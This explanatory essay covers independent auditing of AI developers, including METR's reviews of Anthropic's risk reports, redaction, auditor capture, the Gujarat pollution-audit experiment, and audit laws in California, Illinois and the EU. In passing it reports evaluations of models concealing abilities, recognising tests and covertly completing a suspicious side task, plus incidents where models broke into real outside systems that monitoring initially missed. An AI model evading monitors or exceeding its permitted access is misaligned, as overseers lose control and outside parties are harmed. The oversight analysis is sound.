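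Naming the right conditions also takes judgement. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed claims that had to remain true for its conclusions to cover later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, so a Claude model could have more chances to do harm there than at Anthropic.

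### METR's October 2026 review

In its 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment is when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The report supports the new rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

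Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

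The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought less of its monitoring than a public reader would have.

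This endorsement is much weaker than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. A conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities holds only until the company trains a more capable one. And if a dangerous model would probably pass the tests too, passing them is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and the tests clear 95 per cent of safe models. If they also clear 60 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to only about 7 per cent. If they clear just 5 per cent of dangerous models, a pass lowers it to 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's tests, and an auditor can't work them out by reading a report.

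The review falls short of Level 1 on the assurance scale, because that level includes tests of the system itself. The review still had some value. The reviewers couldn't check the evidence they were given, but they could judge whether it supported the conclusion, and they told the public that it largely didn't.

### Why auditors need people

For METR's earlier review of the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers changed METR's judgement. METR had a significant objection about whether the training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of those tasks. It also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had done a basic check by hand to see whether these looked more worrying than the others. METR then reduced the objection to a minor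 one.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another answer to METR, it said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true ability was probably lower, neither of which readers could have learned from the report. The answer slightly eased METR's worry about the model but made METR expect more undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

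Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody on the audit team can judge the work done in the unmatched roles.

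The lender's test report, for example, records that version 4.2 predicts defaults about equally well for men and women. It doesn't record whether the testers overlooked recent immigrants or chose not to check results for them. An auditor could find out in a ten-minute conversation, or at least learn whom to ask next.

However, people forget things and sometimes have reasons to mislead. Records can also reveal problems that no employee knows about. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found transcripts the search had missed in August, while assembling material for METR, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Interviews could not have uncovered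 it, because nobody at the company seems to have known about it. The company found it because an outsider had asked for the files. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Secrets, security and what readers get to see

Companies have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. If a frontier model's weights leak, whoever has them can run the model without its safeguards. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and a lender's files contain its customers' private data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work.

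Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses of a model on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay there. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some internal values would let a user reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to a particular request, and someone else has to decide whether the objection is justified.

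On-site review is the more flexible arrangement. The auditor works in a secure room at the company, with full access to the model but no way to copy it. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", people who may see the other firm's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them.

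Confidentiality agreements and legal penalties for leaks support these measures. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. This is plausible, but an auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas between them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could improve its audit result by withholding the worst evidence.

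Anthropic adopted a form of on-site review in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received workspace and company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that their access is comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of sensitive information, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September that it could not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable.

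Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost the game on safety. Lilian Edwards, who had warned of a "transparency fallacy" nine years earlier, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. (Both also worry that evaluators who share an office with the staff will lose their independence.)

How much redaction harms an audit depends on what the company removes. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR judged five redacted passages by their scope, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any disagreement. It thought publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding, although some information in one passage could have been published with little harm. Readers could not see the passages, but METR's review gave them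 an outside opinion of what had been removed.

The redactions mattered much more in November 2026. METR had received a private version of the August report and extensive other data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider assessment published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing.

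Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would have been especially useful for other experts to see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can disagree with their judgements and spot evaluators who are too friendly. She also thinks that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

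Deeper access makes this problem worse, because when an auditor sees more secrets, the company may have a legitimate reason to withhold more of the auditor's argument. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's October review, which rested on much less evidence than METR's November assessment. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR far more.

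## How auditors are chosen, paid and supervised

When readers of an audit cannot see the evidence the auditor saw, they need to know what the auditor stands to gain or lose by reporting it honestly. In most kinds of auditing, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Critics fear this leads to capture, in which an auditor or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check.

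A company can capture its auditor without paying a bribe. Suppose the lender hires a firm to audit its loan model, and the firm finds that version 4.2 approves recent immigrants two percentage points less often than other applicants with similar finances. The firm could report this as a fault, or it could call the gap "modest", mention it on page 40 and recommend further monitoring. Nobody could prove the second report false, and the person writing it knows the lender would much prefer it.

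### When softening a report pays

The temptation comes down to a simple inequality. Let L be the fees the auditor expects to lose by reporting honestly, p the chance that someone detects a softened report, and S the penalty if they do. An auditor who cares only about money gains by softening the report when

L > p × S

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an honest report would lose the auditor a client worth $4 million in future fees, and that the penalty for a softened report is $20 million. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the auditor gains $3 million by softening the report. At 25 per cent, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the auditor is $1 million better off reporting honestly. The break-even point is a 20 per cent chance of detection.

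Many auditors would report honestly even at 5 per cent, out of conscience and professional pride. But they would lose clients to firms that didn't, so over time lenient firms would win more of the business.

A regulator can raise the chance of detecting a softened report by re-checking some audits. It can also raise the penalty, but only up to what the auditor can pay. For an audit firm with $3 million in assets, a 25 per cent chance of a $20 million fine has an expected cost of at most $750,000. Alternatively, the regulator can stop the audited company from choosing its own auditor. An honest report then costs the auditor no future fees, and even a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a softened report.

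Penalties work less well if nobody can be certain whether a report was wrong. Suppose the regulator catches 25 per cent of softened reports but also wrongly punishes 10 per cent of honest ones. Softening a report then adds only 15 percentage points to the risk of a penalty. This raises the expected penalty by only $3 million, so softening is profitable again.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that fees influence judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

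### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do these audits. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

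The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200.

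The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, typically within two weeks.
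- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges take independent measurements at some of these plants too, so that they could check the reports of both groups of auditors.

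Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less suspicion than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some firms (15 of the 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

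Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

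Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes support one another. Without re-checks, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to attract clients. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, auditors have a reason not to measure.

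### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, or even to environmental regulation in other countries. The parallel with loan models is fairly close, however, because many lenders have similar systems, and a second auditor with the same logs and a stored copy of version 4.2 should get the same approval rates as the first. A financial regulator could collect a levy from lenders, assign auditors from a list, and repeat one audit in five. If an auditor softened the findings in ten reports and each had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance that none would be re-checked is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

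The regulator would also have to control what the auditor measures, as Gujarat's rules did by specifying the pollutants. The lender's auditor could truthfully report that version 4.2 treats men and women alike without testing how it treats recent immigrants, and a re-check that repeated the same tests would confirm the report. The regulator could prevent this by prescribing a minimum set of tests and letting the second auditor add others.

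Audits of frontier developers differ from the Gujarat audits in more important ways. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas few people are qualified to audit the handful of frontier developers. A random draw from such a short list would often pick someone who had recently worked for the company being audited or a competitor. Each new auditor with access to a model's weights also increases the risk of a leak.

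Competent auditors can also disagree in good faith about the risk of a catastrophe. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, it would partly be rewarding them for guessing that team's conclusion. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit only the parts of a frontier audit that another team can repeat, such as counting the transcripts that the company's monitoring missed.

Professional rules were not enough to make Gujarat's auditors report accurately, and this is the lesson most likely to apply to AI. The auditors had to be certified and rotated, and they could be struck off, but many still reported what their clients wanted.

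### Five ways to appoint an auditor

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee chooses and pays | Audits of large online platforms in the EU | An honest report can cost the auditor the client |
| A central body assigns and pays auditors | The Gujarat experiment | There may be too few qualified auditors to assign |
| Public employees do the audit | US Food and Drug Administration reviews of medical AI | The agency needs enough money and expertise, and may itself be captured |
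| The auditee hires a private auditor, whom a supervisor inspects | Audits of US public companies since 2002 | The supervisor may rarely check the auditor's work |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | METR staff at Anthropic | Evaluators may come to see things as the staff do |

The first design is riskier when auditors have very few potential clients. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued this in *Taming the Few* (2021), after the European Commission proposed yearly independent audits for very large online platforms. With so few platforms, an audit firm that specialises in them may depend heavily on each one. The same would apply to a firm that audits only frontier developers.

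The final law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, limits this dependence, but platforms still choose and pay their auditors. Auditors may not charge fees that depend on the result, sell related services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Gujarat's stricter three-year limit on repeat audits didn't stop the false reports there.

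If the government employs auditors directly, they no longer depend on fees from the companies they audit. But the government then has to come close to matching the salaries that AI companies pay, and an auditor who hopes to work for one of these companies later has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Politicians can also cut the auditors' budget after a company complains.

The fourth design keeps the client relationship but raises the chance of detection. After a series of American accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, also called for companies to change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.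 In 2013, the researchers knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

A regulator can combine these designs. For example, it might let companies choose their own auditors for routine checks, but assign an auditor itself after a serious incident or before the release of a much more capable model. This would need fewer auditors than having the regulator assign one for every audit.

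### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market or into use. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, hiring and education, the provider does this check itself and needs no outside approval. It compares its quality management and technical documentation with the requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies.

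Outside bodies assess AI systems in two cases. If an AI system is part of a product such as a medical device, and the law on that product already requires an outside assessment, the assessor must cover the AI requirements too. Some biometric systems also need an outside assessment unless the provider follows official technical standards or specifications. The assessor is normally a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products. If the police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority does the assessment.

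Companies usually choose and pay their own notified body, so this is a version of the fourth design. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can withdraw their designation. The Act bars notified bodies from helping to design or sell the systems they assess.

None of this applies to the lender, which can assess its own loan model once the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The assessors may report to the head of credit risk, who approved version 4.2 and rejected the human review. They have more to lose than an outside auditor, since an honest report could damage their careers. A public authority can demand the file later, but probably won't unless something draws its attention to the lender. Self-assessment costs far less than sending outsiders to every company, and it may be adequate for many systems. But it isn't a third-party audit, and applicants have little reason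 to trust a lender's declaration of its own compliance.

An independent auditor may also apply criteria that the industry wrote. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for measuring their own systems. Paying the auditor from a central fund would not help, because even an honest auditor will pass a weak system if the standard is weak.

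### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

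Descriptions of earlier, very different versions of SB 813 are still in circulation. In one version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate in its defence. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), describes a later version in which a new seven-member commission would have written safety standards. The legislature dropped the certificates and the commission before the bill became law.

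The final text of *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest, and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses.

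A verification organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. But the company can still hire someone else next time, so the rule doesn't reduce what an auditor can expect to lose by being honest. Market rates may also be too low, as in Gujarat, where they were well below the cost of a proper audit.

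SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation or have an audit. Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in July 2026 that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A company might therefore pay for a favourable audit to help its defence, though the earlier version's certificates would have given it a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor.

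AB 1405 regulates a wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. That would presumably include an audit of whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish. It is less clear whether the law covers someone who only tests how often the lender's model refuses recent immigrants.

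The law sets several rules on independence:

- Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as one.
- They may not audit their own work, such as a control that they designed for the company.
- Nobody who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months may take part.
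- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no waiting period, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as they finish the report. The hope of a job can influence a report as much as the hope of another contract, and AI companies pay well enough to make this a serious weakness.

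Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the state's accountancy board, which investigates. This makes some sense because accountants have long been subject to professional discipline. But the board would have to judge whether an accountant audited an AI system competently, which it does not normally do.

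Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website, and auditing firms are forbidden to stop or punish employees who do. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Removal would be a severe penalty, because the auditor could no longer sell covered audits in California. But the agency has no duty to re-check a sample of audits, so it will have to rely largely on complaints to detect misconduct. A company that is happy with a lenient report won't complain, and few other people will have seen the evidence behind it.

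AB 1405 raises the penalty in the inequality, does little to reduce the fees at stake, and leaves the chance of detection uncertain. The agency could improve this without a new law if it has the staff, because AB 1405 lets it adopt additional professional standards and any regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the scheme. Auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for ten years, so someone could later check their work.

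SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will need the engineers' knowledge, and rivals may expose one another's self-serving proposals. But all AI companies share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

### Evaluators inside the company

In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law should require qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Regulators would block or reverse the release of models that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

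The framework Anthropic published with the essay sets out what should make an evaluator independent. The evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest. The evaluator should also be free to publish its concerns, as long as it protects confidential information. But each developer would still hire its own evaluator, so a strict evaluator could lose the work.

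In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The six METR staff who moved into Anthropic in October are an early trial of the idea. Embedded evaluators can follow decisions as staff make them, hear about failed experiments, and ask questions in person instead of waiting weeks for written answers. In-person answers changed some of METR's earlier judgements.

Embedded evaluators still depend on the company for access, even if it pays them nothing. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. For an organisation whose work requires seeing inside AI companies, losing access could be as damaging as losing a client would be for an accounting firm. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would reduce this dependence.

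Lilian Edwards raised a different objection, cultural capture, in her interview with Krywko. Evaluators who share offices, tools and conversations with a company's staff may gradually adopt the staff's view of which risks are serious. Larger penalties would do nothing to stop this, because the evaluators would sincerely believe what they reported rather than lying for money.

Psychologists have long had a similar worry about accountants. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results are encouraging because the same audit firms reported more truthfully once their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may be in the office every day.

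METR's November finding about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggests that METR's staff were still willing to say things Anthropic might not like. However, they had been there for only a few weeks, and cultural capture would probably take longer.

Rotating the evaluators every year or two would limit the effect, but the team would lose people just as they had learned how the company works. American bank supervisors, who station examiners at the largest banks, face the same trade-off. Colleagues who never work at the company could also review the embedded team's evidence and challenge its conclusions, but only if the company lets the evidence leave its premises.

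### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies' main commitments are to adopt "robust internal controls", to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee that reviews internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories add that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

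The structure resembles financial auditing, where the external auditor also reports to a board committee. This could help, because directors have less reason than a project's managers to hide its faults. But financial auditors also answer to a supervisor that can fine them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and planned to name someone to oversee it and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord does not name any auditors and has no legal force.

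Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for leaving open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms like hers, but her criticism is reasonable. She gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Twenty days before the accord, California had passed a ban on this kind of self-review that takes effect in 2029.

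The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The accord sets no penalty for an auditor who softens a report, although other laws and the risk to the auditor's reputation may deter this somewhat. The signatories could make their audits more credible without waiting for Congress. Each could publish the name of its auditor, the fee, and any other services it buys from the same firm. Each could also appoint its auditor for several years and give up the right to dismiss it over an unfavourable finding.

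## What an audit report must say and what follows from it

An auditor who finds a fault at an AI company can't fix it. Whether the company fixes it depends on what the auditor must report, who can read the report, and what those readers can do. Illinois and the European Union have both written detailed rules on this. The Illinois law covers frontier developers, and its first audits are more than a year away. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, whose auditors have been publishing reports since late 2024.

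### A skipped test in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, but it goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, but the bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House did not amend the bill, so the Act has the same rules on audits, redactions and penalties as the Senate version.

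The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The Act therefore does not cover a loan model that treats immigrants unfairly, even if it refuses many people.

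From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. From that date or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, it must also hire an independent auditor every year.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every substantially modified model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In late 2028, an auditor reads the file on an update released in March. She finds no test result, only a message from a manager saying the previous version had passed easily.

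The developer had to give her all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. But it could make her read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or keeping copies. She might leave with little more than her conclusions, and anyone who doubted them later would depend on the developer having kept the manager's message.

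She then has to decide whether the skipped test is a "material" deviation, a term the Act doesn't define. If it is, her report must describe and explain it, and give any recommendations she has for improving how the developer ensures compliance. The report must also contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
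- the audit's methods and the kinds of information she reviewed;
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the audit firm manages such conflicts;
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer and the audit firm must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the firm and can choose another one next year.

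Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The developer could reasonably remove the name of a pathogen from this report, but not the fact that staff skipped a test. However, nobody reviews the redactions before publication.

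The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy, and even if they ask to see the report, the Act gives them access only "with redactions". This is strange, because they may need the missing passages to decide whether to act. They could perhaps obtain the full report in a lawsuit. The Act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected these offices to have one sometimes.

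The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even a developer just over the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. Nobody else can sue under the Act, but it leaves other legal remedies intact. An injured person might therefore use the report as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

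The Act doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or reply to them. A conscientious developer might change its release software to block any update without a test result. Another might amend its framework to promise the test only after "major" updates, and publish a justification within 30 days. If that developer's staff skipped the test the following year after an update that wasn't "major", the auditor would have no deviation to report.

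### Keeping promises and being safe

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is a fair description of how the Act treats a developer's promises, because an auditor must check whether the developer kept them. The auditor does not have to assess whether the promises were good enough.

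The framework must cover ten subjects, such as cybersecurity, the company's own use of its models, and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so two developers could both receive clean reports even if one takes precautions once a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen and the other waits until a model makes success likely.

Developers also have a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking their framework. An auditor can easily check a promise to test each model for 200 hours, but can rarely show that a developer broke a promise to do "appropriate testing". The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover all ten subjects.

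The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its safety claims, which METR did in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. The Act doesn't forbid this judgement, but a developer that doesn't want it can hire a firm that doesn't offer it.

The audit also covers only one section of the Act. That section includes the framework, the reports that developers publish with new models, and the summaries of internal risks that they send to the state, normally every three months. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor may look at how the framework deals with incidents, but does not have to check that the developer reported all of them.

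One good reason to keep the audit this narrow is that auditors are more likely to agree on whether a test took place than on how safe a model is. Other experts can criticise the framework's thresholds once it is public. Few people could do a broader audit, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise for even this one. But customers and investors would be wrong to read a clean report as a finding that the developer's models are safe.

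### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Commission applies the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT, which it classed as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore presumably need audits under both laws.

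Many of these services use AI in their recommender systems, the Act's term for systems that choose what people see. The companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They also have more specific duties, such as explaining why they removed a post.

Under Article 37, each company hires an auditor every year to check its compliance. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) lists four possible conclusions for each obligation: positive, positive with comments, negative, and a disclaimer of opinion, which means the auditor lacked enough evidence to decide. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures.

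Unlike in Illinois, the company must respond to the audit's recommendations. Within a month it must write an implementation report explaining what it will do about each one, or why it refuses and what it has done instead. It must publish both the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public versions but must send the complete versions to the Commission and its national regulator.

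The Commission can then demand more information, open an investigation, accept binding commitments, or fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which is about 22 days' revenue.

### What the auditors found

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). KPMG compared the published reports and found that in the first round, in late 2024, 72 per cent of the opinions on individual obligations were positive, 17 per cent were positive with comments, and 11 per cent were negative. In the 23 second-round reports covered by KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), the corresponding shares were 79, 15 and 6 per cent.

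The overall opinions look much worse. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, because failing a single obligation is usually enough. Only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and the auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

Many of the failures were in routine work. When someone reports illegal content, the service has to tell that person promptly what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43 per cent of the audit reports were negative on this duty, up from 15 per cent the year before. None were negative on the rules for recommender systems, though some had been the year before.

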